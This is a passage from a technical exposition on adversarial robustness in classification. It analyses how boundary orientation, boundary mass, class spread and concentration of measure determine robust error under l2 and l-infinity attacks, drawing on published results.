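The input (0.32, 0.25) has s = 0.8 and moves to (0.2, 0.6). Its label is 0 under both rules, because 0.32 is below 1/2 and 0.8 is below 1. Its distance to the boundary falls from 0.18 to 0.1. Over the whole square, the robust error rises from 2ε to 4ε − 4ε², which is from 20 to 36 percent at ε = 0.1.

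In 3,072 dimensions, the same construction brings inputs much closer to the boundary. An input with x_1 = 0.9 starts 0.4 from the first boundary, which is 102 brightness levels. Since 0.9 is the 90th percentile of x_1, T sends the input to a point whose average is at the 90th percentile of averages. That average is 1.28 standard deviations above 1/2, or 1.7 levels. T keeps the inputs in the same order along the direction that decides the label, but most of the cube's volume lies very close to the new boundary in the attacker's norm. Because T preserves volume, it offsets the compression in this direction by stretching others, where extra distance does not protect the label.

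### From one coordinate to all of them

The two rules are the ends of a family. Let the label be 1 when the first k coordinates add up to more than k/2. The weight vector then has k ones, so ‖w‖₁ = k, and the distance to the boundary is the gap between 1/2 and the average of those k coordinates. The same argument as before gives

RR_ε(h*) ≈ 2Φ( ε√(12k) ) − 1

The normal approximation is poor for very small k, where the exact formulas are 2ε for k = 1 and 4ε − 4ε² for k = 2. By k = 10 the approximation is within half a percentage point.

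| Coordinates summed (k) | Standard deviation of their average, in brightness levels | Robust error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 52.1 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 23.3 | about 27% |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 72% |
| 1000 | 2.3 | about 99.9% |
| 3072 | 1.3 | all but about 2 in a billion |

The Bayes error is 0 in every row. The robust error passes one half at about k = 39, when a little over 1 percent of the coordinates affect the label.

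The increase is specific to the l-infinity norm. Against an l2 attacker, the denominator of the distance is √k instead of k. This cancels the growth in the spread of the sum, which is also proportional to √k, so an l2 budget of 8/255 gives a robust error between 6.3 and 8.7 percent for every k. At an l2 budget of 0.5, summing all the coordinates helps slightly, because the attacker can defeat the first classifier on every input and the second on only about 92 percent.

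Work on sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, fits this pattern. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds that linear classifiers with fewer nonzero weights are more robust to l-infinity perturbations, as measured by the average perturbation needed to fool them. For l2 perturbations, it finds that a dense model can be nearly optimal under some assumptions about the data. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies the idea to the step before classification. The standard method it replaces compresses each image into a few weighted sums of all its pixels, while the new one uses fewer pixels in each sum. The sparser sums lead to better robustness guarantees and greater robustness in experiments.

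Sparsity is only an option when the labels allow it. If the label depends on the sum of all 3,072 coordinates, a classifier that adds up 100 of them makes mistakes on about 44 percent of clean inputs. A Bayes classifier for the second rule has to use every coordinate, and its near-total failure under attack follows from that. (A classifier that ignores its input altogether does better under attack, with a robust error of 1/2.)

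### Rotating Gaussian data

The quantile map for the cube becomes unwieldy beyond two dimensions. With Gaussian inputs a rotation does the same job. Let the d coordinates of x be independent standard normals, and let the label be 1 when x_1 > 0. Write S for the sum x_1 + … + x_d and define

T(x)_1 = S/√d

T(x)_i = x_i + (x_1 − S/√d)/(√d − 1), for i from 2 to d

The new coordinates sum to √d · x_1, which is positive exactly when x_1 is, so after the map the label is 1 when the coordinates have a positive sum. Applying T twice returns x, so T is injective. It also preserves straight-line distances. T is a reflection, but reversing the sign of x_2 beforehand makes it a rotation without changing any labels.

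The density of a standard normal vector depends only on the vector's length. A rotation or reflection therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, a fact that *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses to simplify its optimisation problem. After T, the inputs have the same distribution, the Bayes error is still 0, and only the boundary's orientation has changed.

Against an l2 attacker the turn makes no difference. The perpendicular distance from an input to its boundary is |x_1| before and after, so the robust error stays at 2Φ(ε) − 1, which is 2.5 percent at ε = 8/255. Against an l-infinity attacker the distance before the map is also |x_1|. After it, the distance is √d · |x_1| divided by d, or |x_1|/√d, and so

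before: RR_ε(h*) = 2Φ(ε) − 1 = 2.5 percent

after: RR_ε(h*) = 2Φ(ε√d) − 1 = 91.8 percent

for d = 3072. Both formulas are exact, because a sum of independent normals is itself normal.

A plot of robust error against the budget is known as a robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that, for a linear classifier, changing the attacker's norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis. Risse and colleagues find the factor. The robust error at an l-infinity budget of ε equals the robust error at an l2 budget of cε, where

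c = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

For the boundary that depends on x_1 alone, c is 1. For the diagonal boundary, c is √d, or 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 becomes an l2 budget of 1.74, the length of a perturbation that moves every coordinate by eight levels. A perturbation of that length is allowed in both cases, and all of it can point towards the diagonal boundary. When x_1 alone decides the label, only 0.031 of the 1.74 points towards the boundary, and the rest runs parallel to it.

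The diagonal is the worst direction, but most directions are nearly as bad. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, a study of linear regression, Ranade and Sahai (2026) note that a random rotation spreads any fixed vector fairly evenly over the coordinates, which makes the ratio c close to √(2d/π), or about 44 for d = 3072. A randomly rotated boundary would therefore have a robust error of about 83 percent on the Gaussian inputs, compared with 2.5 percent in the special case of an axis-aligned boundary.

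The Gaussian figure of 91.8 percent is lower than the second rule's figure in the cube only because Gaussian inputs are more spread out. A standard normal coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.29 for a uniform one, so the same budget is smaller relative to the spread.

### Why small changes add up

The attack on the sum works because the attacker's changes all push it in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives this as the reason linear classifiers are vulnerable. If the average size of a weight is m, the best l-infinity perturbation changes w·x by εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. On handwritten 3s and 7s, such a perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

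Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If each of the 3,072 coordinates moves by an independent random amount of up to eight levels, the average typically moves by about 0.08 levels, whereas a coordinated attack moves it by eight levels. Random shifts make the first classifier wrong on about 1.6 percent of inputs and the second on about 2.0 percent, so the two would appear almost equally reliable in a test with random noise.

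Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The attacker's effect on w·x grows in proportion to d, but w·x grows too, and their ratio stays constant if the pixels and weights keep the same distributions. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a clean error of 2.7 percent. Fooling them on 99 percent of the test images took perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no easier with fifty times as many pixels.

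The objection holds for enlarged images but not for the cube. The difference is in how w·x − b, the quantity the attacker has to overcome, grows with d. In the cube, the coordinates are independent, so their deviations from 1/2 partly cancel and their sum differs from d/2 by an amount that grows only like √d. The attacker's effect grows like d and eventually exceeds that amount. In an enlarged image, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so their deviations add up just as the attacker's changes do, and both totals grow like d.

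Suppose an image has 3,072 coordinates that consist of 12 independent uniform values, each repeated 256 times. The average of all the coordinates equals the average of the 12 values, so the sum rule has the same robust error as for k = 12, about 29 percent. Real photographs fall between independent pixels and exact copies, so the number of pixels alone does not determine their robust error, even for a flat boundary.

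Tanay and Griffin also construct a case in which a linear classifier uses thousands of pixels and is still robust. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A trained linear classifier has weights near 1 on the right half and near 0 on the left, so it adds up about 5,000 pixels. With weights of exactly 1 and 0 and a threshold of 2,500, the sum is 0 or 5,000, and every image is 2,500/5,000 = 0.5 from the boundary. The robust error is 0 for every budget below 0.5, because the pixels that determine the label all have the same value within an image.

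## How probability near the boundary sets the robust error for any shape

The boundaries in the cube and in Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images are flat, so the distance from an input to the boundary has a simple formula. Other boundaries curve or consist of many separate pieces. Whatever the shape, the robust error depends on the probability that an input lies within the attacker's budget of the boundary. For small budgets, an integral over the boundary gives this probability.

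### Boundary mass

The boundary mass of a classifier h is the probability that an input lies within the budget of a point that h labels differently:

B_ε(h) = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) )

The definition of robust error is the same except that it has y in place of the final h(x). If h makes no mistakes on clean inputs, then h(x) = y with probability one, and the two probabilities are equal:

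RR_ε(h) = B_ε(h)

When the Bayes error is zero, the robust error of the Bayes classifier equals its boundary mass in any norm and for any number of classes.

When h does make clean mistakes, an input that it mislabels counts as an error without any attack. An input that it labels correctly counts only if the attacker can change the output. Hence

RR_ε(h) = R(h) + P( h(x) = y, and some δ within the budget changes the output )

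Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the two terms natural error and boundary error, and base their training method, TRADES, on this split. TRADES penalises a network for mislabelling clean inputs. A second penalty, which does not use the label, applies to any difference between the network's output at an input and its output at the worst point nearby.

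Boundary error can be smaller than boundary mass because it leaves out inputs that the classifier already mislabels. With the learned threshold at 0.65 in the one-dimensional example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the classifier's output for inputs between 0.55 and 0.75, so the boundary mass is 20 percent. The classifier already mislabels the inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, so the boundary error is only 10 percent. Adding the clean error of 15 percent gives the robust error of 25 percent.

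Zhang, Peng and Yang use the boundary mass itself, which they call the boundary susceptibility probability. They measure a classifier's robust error by its excess over the Bayes error R*, and prove that for two classes

½ ( R(h) − R* + B_ε(h) ) ≤ RR_ε(h) − R* ≤ R(h) − R* + B_ε(h)

for every classifier and every distribution. The proof considers one input x at a time. Let m be the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the Bayes classifier's chance of a mistake at x. If the attacker cannot change the output at x, the excess there is just the clean excess. If the attacker can change it, both outputs are within reach and one of them is wrong whatever the label is, so the chance of an error is 1 and the excess is 1 − m. The clean excess at x is either 0 or 1 − 2m. Adding 1 for the boundary mass gives at most 2 − 2m, half of which is 1 − m, so the lower bound holds. The upper bound holds because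 1 − m is never more than 1.

The excess can reach either end of the range. With the threshold at 1/2 and a budget of 0.1, the boundary mass is 20 percent. If the input determines the label, the excess is 20 percent. If every label is a coin toss, the Bayes error is 50 percent and the robust error is 60 percent, so the excess is 10 percent, half the boundary mass. If labels are wrong 10 percent of the time, the excess is 18 percent.

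For a given classifier, the boundary mass depends only on the distribution of the inputs, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. Ding and colleagues report a related figure, how often an attack fails to change their trained networks' own predictions.

### A formula for small budgets

Consider a small patch of a smooth boundary, with area dS and unit normal n, the vector of ordinary length 1 at right angles to the patch. Seen closely enough, the patch is flat. The l-infinity distance to a flat boundary is the perpendicular distance divided by ‖n‖₁, so the attacker can cross from perpendicular distances of up to ε‖n‖₁ on either side. The inputs at risk fill a slab of volume 2ε‖n‖₁ dS. Multiplying by the probability density p(x) and adding up the patches gives

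B_ε(h) ≈ 2ε ∫ p(x) ‖n(x)‖₁ dS

where the integral runs over the whole decision boundary. When the classifier makes no clean mistakes, this is also its robust error.

For uniform density, the formula follows from a theorem about volumes. Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, enlarge a set by ε times a convex body C and divide the added volume by ε. As ε shrinks, the result tends to the integral over the set's boundary of

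h_C(n) = the largest value of c·n for c in C

For the l-infinity attacker, C is the cube [−1,1]^d and h_C(n) is ‖n‖₁. For the l2 attacker, C is the unit ball and h_C(n) is always 1. The theorem applies whenever the limit for the ball equals the boundary's ordinary area. This holds, for example, if the boundary is compact, has a normal direction almost everywhere, and is the image of a lower-dimensional region under a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

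*Existence of Anisotropic Minkowski Content* (2025) notes that altering a set on a region of zero volume can change the limit, so the boundary here again excludes isolated exceptions.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) studies the l2 case with a separate density for each class. If both class densities are continuous, the weight at each boundary point is their sum, p(x). If the input density jumps at the boundary, the slabs on either side have different densities, and the sum of these densities replaces 2p(x).

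With zero Bayes error, the individual class densities usually jump at the boundary even if their sum does not. Bungert and Stinson give an example with two classes on neighbouring intervals, each with density 1. The boundary error is 2ε when the threshold lies exactly between the intervals. Moving the threshold by more than ε halves the boundary error, because all the inputs within ε of it on one side are now mislabelled before any attack. The clean error rises by at least as much as the boundary error falls, so the total error does not decrease.

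### Checking the formula on the cube

The inputs in the unit cube have density 1. The boundary x_1 = 1/2 has area 1 and normal n = (1, 0, …, 0), so ‖n‖₁ = 1. The formula gives a robust error of 2ε, which is exact.

For the diagonal boundary, the normal has d entries of 1/√d, so ‖n‖₁ = √d. *Central diagonal sections of the n-cube* (2020) proves that from three dimensions upward the area of this section increases with d, and its limit is √(6/π), or about 1.38. For large d the formula therefore gives

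B_ε(h*) ≈ 2ε √(6d/π)

This is also the first-order term in ε of the normal approximation 2Φ(ε√(12d)) − 1. In two dimensions the area is √2 and the formula gives 4ε, which matches the exact value, 4ε − 4ε², to first order.

At 3,072 coordinates, the result is 77 times as large as for the boundary x_1 = 1/2. The l1 norm of the normal contributes a factor of 55, and the area contributes only 1.38. Tilting a flat boundary cannot increase its area much, because no flat section of the unit cube has an area above √2.

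At a budget of one tenth of a brightness level, the formula and the normal approximation both give 6.0 percent. At one level, the formula gives 60 percent and the approximation gives 55 percent. At eight levels, the formula gives about 480 percent, which is impossible for a probability, because it treats the density of inputs across the boundary as constant. The average of 3,072 uniform coordinates has a standard deviation of only 1.3 levels, so few inputs lie as far as eight levels from the boundary.

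### Curved boundaries and thin regions

Curvature causes a different error. Suppose that the boundary is a sphere of radius ρ, the density around it is uniform, and the attacker has an l2 budget of ε. In the plane, the ring within ε of a circle has an area of 2ε times the circumference, so the formula is exact until ε reaches ρ. In 3,072 dimensions, with a budget of a thousandth of the radius, the volume within ε of the sphere is about 3.5 times what the formula gives. Volume in high dimensions grows so fast with the radius that the layer just outside the sphere holds far more than the layer just inside. The formula is accurate only when ε is small compared with ρ/(d − 1).

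The formula counts inputs twice when regions are thin. Zhang, Xing and colleagues divide [0,1] into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. Every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the Bayes classifier has a clean error of 0 and a robust error of 100 percent. The 1/ε stripes have 1/ε − 1 boundary points between them, and most inputs are within ε of two of these points, so the formula gives 2 − 2ε, or almost 200 percent.

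### Density, area and orientation

The density at the boundary explains the behaviour of the power map. If x is uniform on [−1,1] and u = sign(x)|x|^a, the density of u at a distance t from 0 is t^(1/a − 1)/(2a). For a = 1 this density is 1/2 everywhere, and the linear formula gives the exact robust error, ε. For a = 1/2 the density falls to zero at the boundary, so the linear formula gives 0, while the true robust error is ε². For a = 3 the density is infinite at the boundary and the robust error is ε^(1/3), which is far larger than any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small. The linear formula therefore requires a density that is finite and positive where the labels change.

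The total area of the boundary can be large even if every piece of it is flat. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give the example of standard normal inputs with the rule

y = sign( x_1 x_2 … x_k )

The boundary consists of the k hyperplanes x_i = 0. To change the output, the attacker need only push the coordinate closest to zero across zero. At a budget of 0.01, the boundary mass is 0.8 percent for a single hyperplane and 55 percent for k = 100. The formula gives 80 percent for k = 100, which is too high because the slabs around the hyperplanes overlap. These figures hold for both l2 and l-infinity attackers because each hyperplane is perpendicular to a coordinate axis.

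Lange and Vasilyan study such rules because polynomial regression, the standard efficient way to learn a flat boundary from noisily labelled data, outputs the sign of a high-degree polynomial. This classifier can have nearly the clean error of the best flat boundary but a much larger boundary mass (their term is boundary volume). They add a constraint to the regression that limits how often small random shifts change the output, then relabel the points where shifts still change it too often. The resulting classifier has nearly the clean error of the best flat boundary and a boundary mass at most proportional to the l2 budget plus a chosen accuracy parameter.

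A boundary's orientation affects the robust error through h_C(n), so the effect depends on the attacker. A diagonal boundary is the worst case against an l-infinity attacker but the safest against one with a limit on the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. With that limit, h_C(n) is the largest |n_i|, which is 1 for a boundary facing along an axis and 1/√d for a diagonal one.

The formula can also be written in the old coordinates of a transformed problem. If the map T treats each coordinate separately, the effective budget ε_i = ε/T_i′(x_i) replaces ε in coordinate i:

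RR_ε(g*) ≈ 2 ∫ p(x) ( ε_1|n_1| + … + ε_d|n_d| ) dS

where p, n and the boundary are those of the original problem with zero Bayes error. For small budgets, then, only the slopes of T at the boundary matter. Squeezing a coordinate does no harm where n_i is zero, that is, where a small change in that coordinate runs along the boundary. The map T(x) = x² on [0,1] has slope exactly 1 at the threshold 1/2, and it raises the robust error at budget 0.1 only from 20 to 20.4 percent, although it squeezes inputs together strongly near 0. (A map that jumps at the boundary, like the one that opened a gap there, falls outside the formula.)

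In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers and found that most analyse one property of the data at a time, although most of these properties are hard to change independently. They also report that tightly packed classes are associated with higher robust accuracy. This is consistent with the formula, because robust error rises with the density at the boundary, and inputs packed together well inside their own class do not add to that density.

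### Classes with unequal spread

The Bayes classifier can put its boundary right next to one of the classes, because it compares the two class densities. If one class is much narrower than the other, its density is very high near its centre and negligible a short distance away. The boundary is where the wide class's density becomes the higher of the two, just outside the narrow class.

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2021) analyzes two Gaussian classes under an l2 attacker. If both classes have the same spread in every direction, and it is small compared with the distance D between their means, no perturbation shorter than D/2 changes the Bayes classifier's prediction at almost all inputs. If instead the variance of one class shrinks to zero in some direction while the other class keeps a positive variance in every direction, almost every input of the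 narrow class comes arbitrarily close to the boundary. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions.

One coordinate is enough to see how large the effect can be. Let both classes be equally likely and centred at 0, with standard deviations s and 1. The two densities are equal at ±t, where

t² = 2 ln(1/s) / (1/s² − 1)

and the Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −t and t to the narrow class. For s = 0.001, t is 0.0037, slightly less than one brightness level. The classifier then mislabels 0.02 percent of the narrow class and 0.30 percent of the wide class, so the Bayes error is about 0.16 percent. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move every input in the narrow class out of the interval, and can move into it every input of the wide class that lies within 0.035 of zero, which is 2.8 percent of that class. The robust error is therefore about 51 percent.

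| Standard deviation of narrow class | Bayes error | Robust error at 8/255 | Boundary mass | Small-budget formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.16% | 51.4% | 51.4% | 5.0% |

As the narrow class's width s shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, clean inputs become easier to classify, yet the robust error rises from 13 to 51 percent. The formula is accurate for s = 0.1 but underestimates the robust error by a factor of ten in the other two rows. For s = 0.001, the density rises from 0.4 at the boundary to about 200 at the centre of the narrow class, which is well within the attacker's reach.

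Two classes with standard deviation 1 and means 5.9 apart also have a Bayes error of 0.16 percent, and their robust error at the same budget is 0.18 percent.

Richardson and Weiss tested the effect on images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each of two classes of images and sampled from the fitted mixtures, which gave them realistic images with a known Bayes classifier. They did this for twelve distinctions between faces, such as smiling or not, and for three pairs of handwritten digits. In the symmetric version, all the Gaussians had the same small variance in their narrowest directions. In the asymmetric version, they gave each class an additional, much wider Gaussian centred near the average of all images. Fooling the Bayes classifier for male and female faces took perturbations with an average l2 length of 3.3 on the symmetric images but only 0.9 on the asymmetric ones. The larger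 perturbations visibly altered the faces, while a viewer could hardly notice the smaller ones.

They then trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on the symmetric images. In all fifteen cases, the network was accurate on clean images but easy to fool. For smiling faces, the average perturbation needed to change the prediction was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which looks for a curved boundary with a wide margin, reached 2.23 on the same images. A network's low robustness is therefore weak evidence that the Bayes classifier has a large boundary mass.

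### Learning rates when labels are noisy

Zhang, Peng and Yang also ask how close to the Bayes error a learner can bring the robust error, in the worst case over a large class of distributions. The learner has n labelled examples, and the attacker can move each input by an l2 distance of at most ε. They assume that η(x), the probability of label 1, is continuous, with a degree of smoothness that may differ between coordinates, and that the inputs have a positive density throughout the cube. Their margin condition requires the probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 to be at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α allows fewer inputs whose labels are close to a coin toss.

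These assumptions exclude any problem with two classes and zero Bayes error. Zero Bayes error requires η(x) to be 0 or 1 almost everywhere, but a continuous η that takes both values must lie strictly between them with positive probability, because the density is positive. The rates therefore describe problems with noisy labels, whereas the two rules in the cube have noiseless labels. The two-sided bound on excess error needs none of these assumptions and covers both cases.

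Write β for the smoothness in the roughest coordinate and β̄ for the harmonic mean over all coordinates. When αβ is below 1, the lowest worst-case excess is, up to constant factors,

n^( −(1+α)β̄ / (2β̄+d) ) + ε^( (1+α)β / (β+1) )

The left-hand term is the usual error from learning on a finite sample, and it vanishes as n grows. The attack adds the right-hand term, which remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. Extra smoothness in the other coordinates can speed up learning but does not change the order of the right-hand term. When αβ is above 1, that term is proportional to ε, as in the small-budget formula.

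For αβ below 1, the exponent of ε is less than 1, so the added error shrinks more slowly than ε. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, the added error scales as ε^(3/4), so reducing ε to a sixteenth reduces it only to an eighth. The hardest distributions are those in which η(x) crosses 1/2 many times in narrow intervals. In an interval of width h, a classifier can ignore the crossing, which adds excess clean error of order h^(β+1), or follow it, which adds boundary mass of order ε. The two amounts are equal when h is about ε^(1/(β+1)). At that width, either choice adds error of order ε, and the margin condition allows enough such intervals for the total to exceed order ε.

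Zhang, Peng and Yang also compared ways of choosing how much to smooth a classifier fitted to 400 simulated examples. Choosing by error under attack gave a much smaller boundary mass at higher budgets than choosing by clean validation error, and it raised the clean error only modestly. They then applied their method to 569 breast-cancer cases with three measurements each. Averaged over 17 budgets, the method's test error was 6.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for a neural network trained with PGD and 7.0 percent for one trained with TRADES.

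## When every accurate boundary lies close to most of the data

In the unit cube, the boundary mass ranged from 2ε for a cut along one axis to almost 1 for the diagonal cut, depending on the labels. For some input distributions and norms, however, any boundary that leaves a substantial share of the probability on each side passes close to most of the inputs.

The reason is concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost all points lie close to any set holding half the probability. Write A_ε for the set of points within ε of a set A. The concentration function is

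α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − P(A_ε) over all sets A with P(A) ≥ 1/2

and a distribution is concentrated if α(ε) is tiny for an ε that is small compared with typical distances between inputs.

### From sets to classifiers

Suppose a classifier h outputs one of K labels, and none of the K outputs covers more than half of the probability. Take the inputs with label k that survive every attack. Every point within ε of such an input must also receive the output k, so the survivors lie outside the ε-neighbourhood of the set where h outputs something else. That set holds at least half of the probability, so its neighbourhood misses at most α(ε). Adding up over the labels gives

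RR_ε(h) ≥ 1 − Kα(ε)

The argument holds for a boundary of any shape, and h need not be perfect. The bound does not apply to a constant classifier, but with balanced classes such a classifier is wrong on at least half of the clean inputs.

### The cube and the ball

Ding and colleagues state the result they need for two distributions. For uniform inputs on the cube [0,1]^d and distances in the l2 norm, every set A with P(A) ≥ 1/2 satisfies

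P(A_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + ε√(2π) ) ≥ 1 − exp(−πε²)

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The dimension d does not appear. With two equally likely classes, an l2 budget of 1.03 is enough to defeat every perfect classifier on 99 percent of inputs. Two random points of the cube are about 22.6 apart when d = 3072.

The proof for the cube borrows a theorem about Gaussian distributions.

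1. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for independent standard normal coordinates, no set of probability p has a smaller neighbourhood than a half-space of probability p. The half-space z_1 < Φ⁻¹(p) grows to z_1 < Φ⁻¹(p) + r when the attacker has reach r, so the r-neighbourhood of any set of probability p has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).
2. Applying Φ to each coordinate makes the normal inputs uniform on the cube and brings two points at distance r to within r/√(2π) of each other.
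3. Let B be the set of normal inputs that this map sends into A. Every point within ε√(2π) of B lands within ε of A. So P(A_ε) is at least the probability of the neighbourhood of B with radius ε√(2π), and step 1 bounds that from below.

(The published proof also claims that the inverse map stretches distances by at most √(2π). This is false near the faces of the cube, where the slope of Φ falls towards zero, but the proof doesn't need it.)

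Ding and colleagues apply the theorem to ten equally likely classes and an l2 budget of 0.5. For a perfect classifier, the inputs outside any one class have total probability 0.9, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The attack budget adds 0.5 × √(2π) = 1.25, for a total of 2.53, and 1 − Φ(2.53) is about 0.0056. So at most 0.56 percent of all inputs can belong to a given class and still be classified correctly under attack, or 5.6 percent across all ten. The attacker therefore defeats every perfect classifier on at least 94 percent of inputs. The simpler bound 1 − exp(−πε²) is too weak to show this because it allows up to 46 percent of all inputs to remain correctly classified in each class.

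For the ball of radius 1 the bound does depend on the dimension:

P(A_ε) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε²/4)^d / P(A)

For uniform data on the unit ball, with ten equal classes, d = 3072 and an l2 budget of 0.09, at most 2.2 percent of inputs remain correctly classified under attack. Ding and colleagues report this as a robust error of at least 97 percent. They conclude that uniform data on the cube is more robust than uniform data on the ball, and suggest that this may partly explain why networks resist attacks better on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. However, much of the difference comes from scale. The coordinates of a random point have a standard deviation of 0.018 in the unit ball and 0.29 in the cube. Matching the cube's standard deviation requires a ball of radius 16, which scales the budget from 0.09 to 1.44, nearly three times the budget used for the cube.

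### Why the l2 theorem does not settle the l-infinity case

The cube theorem applies to an l-infinity attacker with a budget of ε = 8/255 only with an l2 reach of ε, or about 0.031. In d = 3,072 dimensions, this attacker can make changes of l2 length up to ε√d = 1.74, but only toward the corners of the l-infinity ball, which is a small cube. Along an axis the attacker can move only ε, so the largest l2 ball that fits inside the cube has radius ε. If the attacker could move 1.74 in every direction, the theorem would imply that about 13 points in a million would withstand the attack, for any two equally likely classes.

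With that reach, the bound guarantees a robust error of 6.27 percent for two equal classes. The cut along one axis has a robust error of 2ε, or 6.27 percent, in every dimension. So the bound is nearly exact, and no theorem could show that an l-infinity attacker with this budget defeats every accurate classifier on most of the cube. The guaranteed error rises slowly with the number of classes, to about 13 percent for ten equal classes and 24 percent for a thousand. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusion from their own version of the theorem, and note that some sets have l-infinity neighbourhoods nearly as small as the bound allows.

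### Which theorems cover a perfect classifier

Shafahi and colleagues drop the assumption of uniform inputs. They require only that each class have a density on the cube that never exceeds some number U. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube, an input from that class is either misclassified or open to an l2 attack of size ε with probability at least

1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, a misprint for the π that its proof gives. The bound holds for every classifier, perfect or not, but weakens as U grows. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, then U = 10, and an attacker with a budget of 1 can defeat the classifier on at least 93 percent of inputs. At a budget of 0.5, this form of the bound guarantees nothing for any class whose density anywhere exceeds about 7.

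In a companion theorem, the attacker may change only a limited number of coordinates, but the size of the changes is not limited. For the same ten classes in 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to any class, changing 136 coordinates is enough to defeat it on 95 percent of inputs.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth generator produces the data by turning random Gaussian vectors into images. They derive upper limits on the robustness of any classifier and show that some perturbations fool several classifiers at once. Such a limit follows from the cube proof if the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor L. The generator can then replace Φ in steps 2 and 3, and for two equally likely classes the attacker defeats a perfect classifier on at least a fraction 2Φ(ε/L)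 − 1 of the inputs. This bound depends on the number of pixels only through L, which is 1/√(2π) for the cube.

Two other well-known results apply only when the classifier makes mistakes on clean inputs. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with two classes on concentric spheres. For any model, they bounded the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input in terms of the clean error. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes the extreme case. Of all error sets with a given probability, a spherical cap has the smallest neighbourhood, so the average distance to an error is greatest when the errors form a cap. Even then, if a classifier mislabels one input in a thousand on a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about 0.06, while two random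 points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

This theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and for the spheres a robust one exists. With radii of 1 and 1.3, a boundary at radius 1.15 is 0.15 from every input. However, a learning algorithm may not find it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere, because points there are generally closer to the inner sphere's points than to one another (about 1.64 against 1.84 for these radii).

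Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a theorem that covers any concentrated space, including the uniform cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that under this theorem an attack succeeds only if the output is wrong for the altered input itself. The attacker therefore has to reach the region where the classifier errs, and a perfect classifier has no such region. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that in product spaces an attacker can find successful perturbations in polynomial time, provided the clean error is not negligibly small.

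### When the data occupy a tiny volume

Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, and Ding and colleagues give an example where the prediction for uniform data is badly wrong. They rounded every pixel of the MNIST handwritten digits to black or white, then trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on its robust error. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the proven limit was 3.00 percent and the clean error was 2.35 percent. If ten equal classes filled the cube uniformly, an attacker with this budget would defeat every perfect classifier on at least 79 percent of inputs. On the original greyscale digits, the same method could only prove a limit of 37.70 percent.

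Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in an exponentially small volume. They call such a class concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property of data that are spread out.

The theorem takes inputs in the n-dimensional unit ball, far enough from its edge that no attack leaves the ball, and an l2 budget of ε. If a classifier has robust error at most δ, then for some class at least 1 − δ of the inputs lie more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Call the region A and its inner part A⁻. Growing A⁻ by ε in every direction stays within A, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of a set grown in this way, gives

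Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε Vol(unit ball)^(1/n)

Since A fits inside the unit ball, the last term is at least ε Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging,

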